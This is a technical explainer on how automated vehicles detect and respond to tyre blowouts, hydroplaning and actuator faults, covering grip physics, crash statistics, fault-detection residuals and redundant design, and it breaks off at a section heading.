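# How self-driving cars handle tyre blowouts, hydroplaning and transmission faults

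## Tyre grip, vehicle faults and driving without a human

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision, within set conditions. Robotaxis and a small number of freight trucks now use such systems on public roads with nobody at the wheel. As with any vehicle, a tyre can burst, a gearbox can jam, or standing water can lift the tyres off the road. A human driver feels such trouble through the seat and steering wheel and improvises, while a driverless vehicle must detect it with sensors, keep control using the parts that still work, and stop somewhere acceptable.

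How hard it is for a self-driving car to handle a tyre blowout, hydroplaning or a transmission fault depends mostly on how much force the tyres can still produce and how fast the car is going when the problem starts.

### Grip and its limit

Apart from gravity and air drag, every force that slows, speeds up or turns a car acts through its contact patches, the small areas of rubber touching the road. Air pressure carries most of the weight, so the area of a patch is roughly the load on the tyre divided by the pressure inside it. A 1,500 kg car puts about 3,700 newtons on each tyre. At 230 kilopascals (33 psi), each patch is about 160 square centimetres, the size of a postcard.

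The friction coefficient, written μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can produce divided by the load on it. It is roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt, often around 0.5 on a wet road, and about 0.1 on ice. These figures are approximate because μ also varies with the tyre's tread depth and rubber compound, and with temperature and speed.

Stopping distance follows directly. Braking has to remove the vehicle's kinetic energy, ½mv², and the tyres can remove at most μmg of it per metre travelled. The mass m cancels, which leaves a shortest possible distance of

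d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed and g is 9.81 m/s². From 65 mph (29 m/s) a car needs about 54 m at μ = 0.8 and about 143 m at μ = 0.3, a plausible value for packed snow or a very slick wet road. Neither number includes reaction time, and every second of delay adds another 29 m. Because speed enters as a square, the same car at 30 mph needs only about 11 m and 31 m. A loaded truck does worse than the formula suggests at first sight, since truck tyres use harder rubber with less grip and air brakes take a moment to build up pressure.

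A tyre produces force only by slipping a little. Wheel slip is the difference between a wheel's rolling speed and the vehicle's speed over the ground, as a fraction of the vehicle's speed. If the car travels at 29 m/s and the tread rolls at 26 m/s, slip is about 10%. On dry asphalt, braking force usually peaks between 10% and 20% slip, then falls as the wheel approaches lock-up at 100%. A locked wheel also cannot steer, because friction on a sliding tyre opposes the slide whichever way the wheel points. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure many times a second to hold slip near the peak.

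When a car corners, each tyre points a few degrees inside the direction it is travelling. This difference is called the slip angle. The rubber in the contact patch bends sideways, and that distortion pushes the car round the bend. The sideways force grows almost in proportion to the slip angle at first, then flattens, and on a typical car tyre it peaks somewhere short of ten degrees. Steering further past that peak doesn't make the car turn more sharply.

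Braking and cornering draw on the same grip. If Fx is the braking force, Fy the sideways force and Fz the load on the tyre, then to a good approximation

√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μFz

Cornering and braking share a tyre's total grip, a limit engineers call the friction circle. A car on a flat curve of 400 m radius at 65 mph needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, about 2.1 m/s². On dry asphalt the tyres can supply 7.8 m/s² in total, which leaves nearly all the braking (7.6 m/s²) available. At a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.3 the total is 2.9 m/s², and only about 2.1 is left for braking. At μ = 0.2 the total is just below what the curve needs, and the car runs wide even without braking. A control system that brakes hard in response to a fault in a bend or on a wet road can therefore cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

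### Yaw, understeer and oversteer

A vehicle can also spin when it has plenty of total grip, if the forces on its tyres are unevenly distributed. Uneven forces can create a yaw moment, which is a turning force about the vehicle's vertical axis. If the right-hand wheels brake 2,000 newtons harder than the left-hand ones, and each wheel sits 0.75 m from the car's centreline, the result is a yaw moment of 1,500 newton-metres that turns the nose to the right. A flat tyre or a seized brake creates a yaw moment without any steering input. The driver or the computer then has to steer against it, which uses up sideways grip.

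In a steady bend, the sideways forces at the front and rear axles balance. If the front tyres reach their grip limit first, the car understeers, turning less than the steering angle implies and drifting towards the outside of the bend. If the rear tyres reach their limit first, the car oversteers, turning more than the steering angle implies as its tail swings out. Oversteer is generally more dangerous because the rotation increases the rear slip angle further, and the car can spin within a second or two. Slowing down often corrects understeer.

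Nearly all new cars have electronic stability control, which compares the steering angle with the measured rate of turn and brakes single wheels to stop a skid. It corrects oversteer by braking the outer front wheel, which creates a yaw moment against the spin, and typically corrects understeer by braking the inner rear wheel. Self-driving cars have the same system, but its designers tuned it for a vehicle with four sound tyres.

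Heavy trucks can also jackknife or roll over. In a jackknife, the tractor's drive axle slides, the trailer pushes from behind and the vehicle folds at the hitch. A loaded trailer has a high centre of gravity, so it may tip over at a sideways acceleration of 0.35 to 0.4 g, well before its tyres would slide on a dry road.

### What Level 4 changes

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, a human supervises constantly. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the automation must handle its own failures within set conditions, with no human expected to take over. Level 5 is the same but without the set conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, classes Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems and Level 2 as driver assistance, according to its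 *Summary Report* (2022) on its crash-reporting programme.

For vehicle faults, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. In an ordinary car, the driver backs up many components. If the power assistance for the brakes fails, a hard push on the pedal still moves the brake fluid. If the steering motor fails, the column still connects the driver's hands to the wheels. The driver may also notice a vibration, a smell or a pull to one side. At Level 4, the vehicle has to do all of this itself. Tesla's Cybercab is an extreme case. The two-seat robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (November 2026).

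The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which an automated driving system is approved to operate. A company can exclude freeways to reduce the energy in any crash, and heavy rain to reduce the chance of very low tyre-road friction (μ). But rain can start in the middle of a trip, and a tyre can burst on any road. When the vehicle can no longer continue safely, it tries to reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition.

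### How often vehicle defects lead to crashes

The best official US figures on crash causes come from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which investigators went to crash scenes between July 2005 and December 2007. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) covers 5,470 of these crashes, all involving light vehicles and weighted to represent about 2,189,000 nationwide. Investigators assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the failure or degradation of a vehicle component in about 2%, and to the environment in another 2%. The remaining 2% had no known critical reason. Slick roads accounted for about half of the environmental group, some 26,000 crashes. The vehicle group breaks down as follows.

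| Component | Estimated crashes | Share of vehicle-related crashes | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres or wheels | 15,000 | 35% (±11.4) | 0.7% |
| Brakes | 10,000 | 22% (±15.4) | 0.5% |
| Steering, suspension, transmission or engine | 2,000 | 3% (±3.3) | 0.1% |
| Other or unknown | 17,000 | 40% (±24.0) | 0.8% |

The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in a chain. Investigators normally recorded only one per crash, which can leave out earlier failures, and NHTSA cautions against reading it as the cause or as an assignment of fault. If a tyre loses pressure and the driver then jerks the wheel and leaves the road, the last failure is arguably the driver's. The survey lists "overcompensation" and "poor directional control" as driver performance errors, a category with about 210,000 crashes, nearly five times the vehicle-related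 total. Driving too fast for conditions also counts as a driver error, so many crashes on wet roads are presumably recorded that way too.

Investigators also judged the vehicles mainly by looking at them from outside. At the roadside they could see a bald tyre but would usually miss a failing gearbox, so the 3% figure for steering, suspension, transmission and engine faults is weak evidence that such faults are rare.

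A separate NHTSA study used the same survey to examine tyre problems before the crash, including blowouts, flats and degraded tyres. At least one vehicle had such a problem in 9% of the crashes, according to a summary in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet (2012), while a tyre or wheel was the critical reason in 0.7%. Half of the crashes with tyre problems involved a single vehicle, against 31% of the others, which is consistent with drivers losing control on their own. A worn tyre may be present in a crash without contributing to it, so the share of crashes in which tyres mattered is probably between 0.7% and 9%.

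US rules have since made tyre-pressure warnings and stability control standard on new light vehicles, and both should have reduced these numbers. The survey's results cannot be applied to heavy trucks.

The survey includes only crashes, which is its largest gap for driverless vehicles. It leaves out every blowout in which the driver steered safely to the shoulder. An automated driving system has to manage those cases too, so the 2% figure does not measure the risk that would remain if software replaced the driver and made no driving errors.

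### The public record on automated vehicles

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Under the original terms, a company had to report a crash if it caused injury or property damage and the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA had received reports of 130 crashes by mid-May 2022.

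NHTSA lists several weaknesses in these data. Companies need not report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Two companies may report the same crash, and first reports may contain unverified information. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. The narrative matters most for mechanical faults, because a burst tyre would be described there.

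The most thorough official analysis is *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, by Christopher Wiacek of NHTSA (2026). It covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, of which 1,437 involved light vehicles and 37 heavy ones. Vehicles with no safety driver accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025.

Wiacek's team sorted the crashes by type and by what the vehicle was doing beforehand. Among light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes, 21% were sideswipes or angled impacts between vehicles heading the same way, and 20% fell into a miscellaneous group, mostly other vehicles reversing into the automated one. The automated vehicle was in front in 97% of the rear-end crashes. In about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still.

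None of the categories covers mechanical failure. A car that lost a wheel and hit a kerb might count as a collision with a stationary object, and one that slid off a wet road might be among the roadside departures, which make up about 2% of the light-vehicle crashes. The 71 crashes under "other accident type" could include a few more. The analysis therefore gives no estimate of how often faults contribute. The low number of roadside departures is only mildly reassuring, because the average speed limit at the crash sites was 30 mph, and a car at that speed has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph. As in the older survey, a vehicle that suffered a fault and stopped without a crash does not appear in the data.

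### Where driverless fleets run in late 2026

Passenger services run mainly on city streets. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, serves 13 areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) and 15 metro areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). It had offered freeway rides in five of them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

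That freeway service has stopped twice this year. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that Waymo suspended it in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to restore it in late July. On November 5 three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo withdrew freeway rides in every market the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. At the end of November Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported a recall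 of all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet, for which the interim remedy is to remove freeway driving. Vehicle faults played no part in these events, but the withdrawal keeps Waymo's passengers away from the speeds at which a fault would be most dangerous.

According to Kothari, Tesla runs robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the Bay Area with supervising drivers. In September the robotaxis still could not use highways. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reported a complaint from a rider whose short trip took more than an hour on surface roads.

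Long-haul trucks, by contrast, spend most of their time on interstates, where traffic commonly moves at 65 mph or more. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) described a route of over 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix and a driverless fleet of 10 trucks in December 2025, which the company later cut back while it prepared new hardware. With its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) announced a second-generation driverless truck and said it was positioned to put "hundreds" on the road in 2026. Its competitor Kodiak planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). So for now, a driverless vehicle that bursts a tyre at 65 mph is most likely to be a heavy truck, but heavy trucks accounted for only 37 of the 1,493 crashes in Wiacek's analysis.

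## Detecting that a part has failed

An automated vehicle's computer keeps sending commands meant for a healthy vehicle until it detects that a tyre has burst or a steering motor has jammed. Fault detection software compares the vehicle's behaviour with that expected of a healthy one and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. Setting that limit is difficult because lowering it to catch faults sooner also produces more false alarms.

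### From sensor reading to alarm

Take the yaw rate, the speed at which a car turns about its vertical axis. A gyroscope measures it, often 100 times a second. Meanwhile a model predicts it from the commands the computer has just sent. For a car well below its grip limit, a standard formula is

ω̂ = vδ / (L + Kv²)

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians, L the distance between the axles, and K a constant for how much the car understeers as its speed rises. The residual is the measured yaw rate ω minus the prediction:

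r = ω − ω̂

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) with its front wheels straight, so the model predicts a yaw rate of zero. A brake is dragging on the left, and the gyroscope measures 0.05 radians per second, about 3° a second. The residual is 0.05 radians per second. Multiplying it by the speed gives the unwanted sideways acceleration, here 1 m/s².

Even a healthy car has a residual, caused by sensor noise, sloping roads, crosswinds and simplifications in the model, so the software raises an alarm only above a threshold. This is often set at three times the standard deviation of the residual on a healthy vehicle. Bilban and İnan (2026) measured that standard deviation for a simulated Tesla Model 3 in *Operating-Condition Residual Normalization*. Above 15 m/s it was 0.0026 rad/s, which puts the threshold at about 0.008 rad/s, and the dragging brake would produce a residual six times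 that. Between 2 and 5 m/s the standard deviation was 0.41 rad/s, or 158 times larger, so the same fault would be indistinguishable from noise. It is larger at low speeds because the formula assumes that the car has settled into its turn, which isn't true when the car is pulling away or braking.

One threshold for all speeds is therefore a poor choice. When Bilban and İnan divided the residual by its usual size at each speed, their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faults caught, rose by 21.8 points out of 100. Replacing their alarm rule with a standard statistical test changed it by only 0.09. Modelling the healthy vehicle accurately seems to matter much more than the choice of alarm rule. However, they simulated faults by adding false readings to recorded yaw-rate signals, and real faults may be less regular.

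### Delay and false alarms

Engineers can suppress false alarms by raising the threshold, averaging the residual over a longer window, or waiting for several high readings in a row. All of these delay the real alarm as well. If a fault makes the residual jump from zero to a steady value f, and the software averages over a window of length T, the average reaches the threshold θ after

t = Tθ / f

With a half-second window and a threshold of 0.008 rad/s, the dragging brake triggers the alarm after 0.08 s. A fault a fifth as strong takes 0.4 s, and one with a residual below 0.008 rad/s never triggers the alarm.

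Kim and Kim (2026), in *Active Fault-Tolerant Control for Steering Actuator Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, found the same pattern in simulation. They gave the steering actuator, the motor that turns the front wheels, a constant offset from its commanded angle. At 100 km/h, their software took about 606 ms to detect an offset of 1°, in which time the car travelled 17 m, and 76 ms to detect an offset of 5°, in which time it travelled 2 m. The software estimated the offset from the car's motion, smoothed the estimate over 0.15 s, and kept the alarm on briefly after the signal dropped to stop it flickering. Because the smoothing window was so short, most of the 606 ms must have passed before the estimate grew large enough to trigger the alarm. Kim and Kim recorded no false alarms and no missed faults, but each run was a lane change lasting about 20 seconds, too short to show how often false alarms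 would occur in a day's driving.

Detection delay matters because a vehicle under a constant sideways acceleration a drifts d = ½at² off its line in time t. At 1 m/s², it drifts 0.13 m in 0.5 s and 1.1 m in 1.5 s. A truck 2.6 m wide in the centre of a 3.7 m lane has 0.55 m to spare on each side and would cross the line after about a second. These figures are pessimistic, because an automated vehicle's normal steering control corrects for drift whether or not the software has found the fault. But that control is designed for sound tyres and actuators, and it does not make the vehicle stop.

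False alarms are harder to judge from published figures than delays. Bilban and İnan's detector raised an alarm on 0.76% of fault-free readings. At 100 readings a second, this came to 309 separate alarms an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The rate was highest at a standstill (1.21%) and lowest above 10 m/s (0.26%). A designer who assumed that the readings followed a bell curve would also have been misled, because 1.45% of them lay beyond three standard deviations, about eleven times the predicted share. A driverless truck cannot pull over for alarms this frequent, so they could only prompt a second, independent check.

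Faults that grow slowly take the longest to detect. When Bilban and İnan increased the false reading gradually from zero, it took about 2.7 s just to exceed the normal size of the residual.

### Wheel, steering, current and temperature signals

The yaw rate shows that the vehicle is turning wrongly, but other signals are needed to narrow down the cause. Each wheel has a speed sensor for the anti-lock brakes, and comparing the four readings reveals a wheel that is dragging, locked or spinning freely. Another sensor measures torque in the steering. If the vehicle needs a steady torque to hold a straight line, something is pulling it to one side.

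An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so current indicates how hard the motor is working. High current with little movement suggests a jam, while a motor that turns far too easily may have lost its connection to the wheels. Temperature sensors on brakes, bearings and motors can catch a dragging brake or a failing bearing, but heat takes seconds or minutes to build up, so they are useful for early warning of wear and little help when a part breaks suddenly.

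Even a healthy actuator can be hard to model. *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) describes models of how an electric car's motor torque, brake pressure and steering angle follow their commands during automated parking. Some of the recorded brake pressure did not come from the commands, because the car's auto-hold function kept the brakes on by itself. A detector that simply compared the measured pressure with the pressure predicted from the commands would flag this as a fault. The pressure also released so slowly that the brake model needed one second of past data instead of 50 ms.

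### Tyre pressure

Direct tyre-pressure monitoring systems have a battery-powered pressure sensor inside each wheel, attached to the valve or clamped to the rim, which transmits its readings by radio. Indirect systems infer the pressure from wheel speed. A wheel with rolling radius R on a car travelling at speed v turns at a rate of v/R, so it turns faster when its tyre loses pressure and R shrinks.

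A tyre that loses pressure turns only slightly faster, by 0.3% if its radius shrinks from 320 mm to 319 mm. An ordinary bend can have a similar effect. On a curve of 400 m radius, the outer wheels of a car with 1.5 m between left and right wheels travel nearly 0.4% further than the inner ones. Software can cancel this out by comparing diagonal pairs, since each pair has one inner and one outer wheel, but the comparison misses pressure loss that is equal in all four tyres. *Wireless Monitoring of Automobile Tires for Intelligent Tires* lists other weaknesses of indirect systems, including errors when road conditions change and the need to recalibrate after a tyre change. Newer indirect systems look for shifts in the tyre's vibration frequency, because a soft tyre is less stiff. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes one that uses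 a neural network to pick out the pressure-related frequencies.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires a warning light to come on within 20 minutes of a tyre's pressure falling to 25% below the recommended value, which is about 173 kilopascals for a tyre with a recommended pressure of 230. That delay is harmless for a slow leak, because a tyre losing 10 kilopascals an hour loses only about 3 more in that time. But a blowout can be complete within 0.1 s, according to *A Three-Dimensional Integrated Non-Linear Coordinate Control Framework*, and a vehicle at 65 mph could travel nearly 22 miles in the 20 minutes allowed for the warning.

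The rule has other gaps for a driverless fleet. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also allows the car 20 minutes to warn of a fault in the monitoring system itself. The standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, because it applies only to vehicles up to 4,536 kg and excludes those with dual wheels on an axle, according to NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure FMVSS 138 Tire Pressure Monitoring Systems*.

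Many pressure sensors react faster than the law requires, but they usually transmit only at intervals to save their batteries, and a violent burst can destroy the sensor along with the tyre. A driverless vehicle therefore needs another way to detect a blowout. *Development of Active Control Strategy for Flat Tire Vehicles* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2014) proposes using the wheel-speed sensors alone, either to save the cost of pressure sensors or to back them up.

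### Finding the part and measuring the damage

Detection is a yes-or-no decision. Working out which part has failed, which engineers call isolation, is "significantly more difficult", according to the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017). The usual method is to compute several residuals that respond to different faults and see which have changed. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) applies this to a turbocharged engine, starting with one residual for each of seven sensors and adding more to separate faults that look alike. The typical patterns for a car's steering, brakes and tyres would be roughly these.

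| Cause | Wheel speeds | Pull on a straight road | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft front-left tyre | Front left turns faster | To the left | Low pressure reading |
| Dragging front-left brake | Front left turns slightly slower | To the left | Hot brake |
| Steering actuator offset | Nearly normal | To either side | Steering angle differs from command |
| Faulty yaw-rate sensor | Normal | None | Cameras show the car on course |
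| Slippery road | Several wheels slip under braking or power | Usually none | Low steering torque in bends |

Real faults don't fit these patterns neatly. If a miscalibrated angle sensor causes the steering offset, the measured angle matches the command, and the fault shows only in the car's motion. Kim and Kim therefore estimated the offset from that motion.

Niggemann (2026), in *LaplaceDiag*, starts from the same problem, that different faults can produce similar observations. The method trains a neural network on a healthy machine, keeping its prediction from past measurements separate from a table of how strongly each actuator affects each sensor. In operation, the network stays fixed and the software re-estimates only the table. If one actuator's column changes by more than normal variation, the method flags that actuator and the equipment around it as possible sources of the fault.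 Niggemann tested the method on two datasets and presents it as a step between detecting an anomaly and identifying the broken part.

Once the software has a suspect, it has to estimate how bad the damage is. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, a survey of 172 publications, gives the common way to express this:

u_f = εu + u₊

Here u is the command, u_f is what the actuator delivers, ε is its effectiveness between 0 and 1, and u₊ is an unwanted addition. A brake with ε = 0.6 and no addition delivers 60% of the commanded braking. Steering stuck at 2° has ε = 0 and u₊ = 2°. Kim and Kim's larger offset has ε = 1 and u₊ = 5°. A burst tyre doesn't fit the formula because it changes how the vehicle responds to every command. Stolte therefore treats it as a separate category.

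The last step is to send a message to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. The most important information in it is what the vehicle can still do, such as how hard it can brake and steer. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses a coarse version of this, with two thresholds per residual. Crossing the lower threshold puts the car into a degraded mode. The car makes an emergency stop if the residuals for satellite positioning and lidar (a laser scanner) both cross the higher threshold, or if those for one other specific group of sensors cross it alone.

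### A broken part or a slippery road

Low grip and a broken part can produce the same residual. A car following a bend of 400 m radius at 29 m/s (65 mph) needs a yaw rate of 29/400, or 0.0725 rad/s. If the road is icy and μ is 0.15, the tyres can supply only 1.47 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which limits the steady yaw rate to about 0.051 rad/s. On a dry road, a steering actuator that delivers only 70% of the commanded angle also gives a yaw rate of about 0.051 rad/s. In both cases the residual is about −0.022 rad/s and the car runs wide.

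If the actuator is weak, the computer should command more steering. On ice, more steering doesn't help because the front tyres are already at their limit.

The clearest way to tell a failed part from a slippery road is to check whether the actuator carried out the computer's command. A weak steering actuator leaves the front wheels short of the commanded angle, whereas on ice they reach it and the car still fails to turn. Driving straight also helps, because a soft tyre or a dragging brake pulls the car to one side and a slippery road by itself does not. A fault also persists as the car moves, while grip changes along the road. Low grip tends to affect several wheels at once, although ice under only the left wheels can look very like a fault on the left side.

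A failed part and a slippery road are hard to tell apart partly because both are diagnosed from the same data. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) classifies the road from wheel speeds, accelerations, yaw rate, steering angle and wheel torques, so a fault that distorts one of these signals could also distort the estimate of grip. Low grip doesn't necessarily prevent fault detection, though. Across Bilban and İnan's 25 simulated drives, the share of faults large enough to detect correlated only weakly with friction (0.29) but very strongly with the size of the model's own errors (−0.95). The vehicle can also react before it identifies the cause, since slowing down gently is a sensible first response to either.

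### Learned detectors

Some recent detectors learn the signs of a fault from examples. *Tire Blowout Detection Algorithm for Vehicles Based on PSO-SVM* (2025) selected the five most useful of 22 signals that differed between blowouts and normal driving. It used them to train a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two classes of examples, and tuned it to reduce missed blowouts, false alarms and delay together. The detector made no errors in 90 simulated cases that included potholes and bumps. But a detector with a true error rate of about 3% could also get through 90 trials without an error, and a truck hits far more than 90 bumps in a day.

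Simulated data can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Biddle and Fallah trained a similar system to recognise faults in steering, brake and torque sensors, and cautioned that their noise-free simulations probably inflated its accuracy, according to *Classifying Automated Driving Systems Using Telematics Data*. Bilban and İnan used machine learning only to correct the formula for the healthy car. They trained the correction on four simulated towns and tested it on a fifth. Average performance barely changed, but the F1 score in the worst scenario rose from 65 to 80.

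Real blowout data remain scarce. Kanthala, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Tire Blowout Experimental Platform for Dynamics and Control Validation*, built a wheel with several valves that open together by remote control, because researchers lacked a way to check their models on the road. Kim and Kim measured their 76 ms and 606 ms in simulation, using a detector based on physics rather than training data, so these figures are best read as what is possible under good conditions.

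### A thousand checks, ten times a second

Among the trucking companies, Kodiak has given the most specific public figure for fault monitoring. Its chief technology officer, Andreas Wendel, said in *Q&A*, an interview with the magazine of the engineering society ASME, that its trucks check for over 1,000 fault conditions 10 times a second, including tyre pressure or a blowout. *Kodiak Robotics demonstrates safety fallback system* (Butcher, 2022) reported that the checks cover the engine, oil level, tyres, sensors and software, and that the truck pulls over if any critical component leaves its acceptable range. Duvallet's *Fallback* describes how the controller then switches from the normal path to a fallback path that the planner has already prepared.

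How often a system checks for faults limits how quickly it can detect one. At 10 checks per second, a truck going 65 mph travels 2.9 m between checks, and a system that waits for three bad readings in a row would need 0.2 to 0.3 s.

The number of checks is a limited guide to safety because it does not show which faults the checks cover, how small a fault each can detect, or how long the signal takes to change. A temperature checked ten times a second can still read normal while a bearing is failing. The published accounts also count different things. Wendel spoke of fault conditions, Duvallet of components, and Butcher of processes and components.

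The rate of false alarms is also unknown. A thousand checks run ten times a second make 36 million checks an hour. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the truck would raise an average of 36 false alarms an hour. Keeping false stops to one per 1,000 hours would require a chance of about one in 36 billion. Kodiak's trucks evidently don't stop that often, so the software must filter its readings heavily, which adds some delay. The trade magazine FleetOwner reported that the truck detected a blowout "immediately" in a track test, but that isn't a measured time.

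Companies test the whole chain by causing faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. Duvallet describes someone cutting a sensor cable in the cab, as well as track tests on curves and near objects. Aurora's trucks complete dozens of such tests every day, according to Aurora's *Capability spotlight fault management*. Unlike simulations, these tests can measure delays on real hardware, but they only cover faults that engineers thought of.

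### Inspections and faults that no sensor watches

People still find many faults before a trip starts. Espinosa's *Building a safety culture* describes the routine for Kodiak's test trucks with safety drivers aboard. Before every trip, the driver checks the brakes, fluid levels, tyre pressure, and the sensors with their connectors and mounts. The driver inspects the truck and trailer again at every meal, fuel and rest stop, and technicians do more thorough inspections weekly, monthly and quarterly.

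Without a driver, nobody checks the truck along the way unless the company stations people at its stops. If it doesn't, a fault that starts an hour after departure would go unseen by a person until the next depot, which may be hundreds of miles away. Software can do some of these checks. A patent on autonomous trucks, summarised in longform.social's *Prevention, Detection and Handling of Tire Blowouts on Autonomous Trucks* (2025), proposes estimating the chance of a blowout before and during the trip from tyre pressure, temperature and the weight and position of the cargo.

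Most vehicles have no sensors for cracks in suspension arms, chafed brake hoses or loose wheel fasteners, and loose fasteners can cause a wheel to come off. *Application of Wireless Accelerometer Mounted on Wheel Rim for Parked Car Monitoring* notes that loosening bolts are hard to detect in normal use and that few sensors exist for them. It proposes a small accelerometer on the rim, lighter than a tyre-pressure sensor, to detect loosened bolts before the car sets off.

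A human driver may notice a loose wheel as a wobble or a clicking noise. An automated vehicle's motion sensors could in principle pick up the same vibration, which would repeat with each turn of the wheel, about 14 times a second for a car at 65 mph. An unbalanced tyre vibrates at that frequency too, so the software would again have to isolate the cause. For now the main protection is a mechanic tightening the wheel nuts with a torque wrench. Truck mechanics commonly retighten them 50 to 100 miles after fitting a wheel, which on a driverless route requires a planned stop where someone is waiting to do it.

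## Redundant steering, brakes, power and computers

Once the software has identified a failed part, the vehicle needs another way to do that part's job. Engineers call this redundancy. The vehicle can carry a spare, such as a second steering motor, or use working parts to do the job, such as braking the left wheels to turn left when the steering fails. Company documents mostly describe spares, but there is a large academic literature on using working parts as substitutes.

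### Fail-operational design

When the power steering in an ordinary car fails, it only has to switch itself off, because the driver can still turn the wheel. Engineers call this fail-silent. A driverless vehicle has nobody to take over, so its steering must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, possibly at reduced capacity. Aurora defines a truck as fault-tolerant if it can still safely stop or pull over, even if it can't finish the trip.

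How many faults a vehicle should survive depends partly on cost. Nuclear plants and aircraft usually carry three or more of each critical system, and the Space Shuttle had five general-purpose computers. Carmakers face much more pressure on cost. According to *Trends in vehicle motion control for automated driving on public roads* (Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues, 2019), a review written mostly by Volvo engineers, the designs proposed for Level 4 vehicles tolerate at least one fault. After that first fault, the vehicle is usually running on its last working channel, so it should stop soon.

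### Which failures matter most, and how fast

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. It scores each hazard on how badly it could injure someone (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4) and how hard the hazard is to control (C1 to C3). The scores combine into an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. Hazards below A are labelled QM, for quality management, meaning normal good practice is enough. Klomp and colleagues give these examples.

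| Failure | Scores | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Steering lost on a highway | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Brakes lost in a city | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Sudden braking on a highway | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Braking stuck at a constant value on a highway | S2, E4, C2 | B |
| Drive lost on a highway | S1, E4, C1 | QM |
| Drive lost at a railway crossing | S3, E1, C2 | QM |

These ratings largely explain what manufacturers duplicate. A car that loses drive can still steer and brake, so the standard ranks that failure lowest. But the controllability score is based on a person being able to react. If nobody can, and the score for losing drive on a highway rises from C1 to C3, the same table gives level B instead of QM. At the railway crossing, the level rises to A. An automated driving system can also react, but someone has to show that it does.

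Klomp and colleagues give a target of at most 10 failures per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour) for a level D hazard.

ISO 26262 also defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from when a fault occurs to when it would cause a dangerous event if nothing intervened. The system has to detect the fault and begin emergency operation within that interval.

When steering fails in a bend, the backup has little time to take over. In a vehicle test described by Klomp and colleagues, a car lost its steering torque while rounding a bend of 50 m radius at 70 km/h. The forces on the front tyres swung the steering wheel back to centre within about 0.8 s, and the car quickly left its lane. They chose an extreme bend (about 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration) to make the effect obvious. On a gentler curve of 400 m radius at 65 mph, a vehicle whose front wheels straightened at once would accelerate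 outwards at 2.1 m/s² relative to its lane. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.7 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side and would cross the line in about 0.9 s. A truck with 0.55 m to spare would take 0.7 s. The system has to detect the fault, switch to the backup and correct the path within that time.

During emergency operation, ISO 26262 allows the remaining parts to have a lower integrity level than the hazard normally requires, but only for a limited time, because a second fault is unlikely to follow so soon. If the surviving steering channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours, it has about a 1 in 600,000 chance of failing during a ten-minute drive to an exit, but a 1 in 10,000 chance during a ten-hour drive to the depot. Instead of stopping, a vehicle can continue under restrictions that make the remaining hazards less severe. For example, a truck on its second steering motor might continue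 at low speed.

### Duplicating each part

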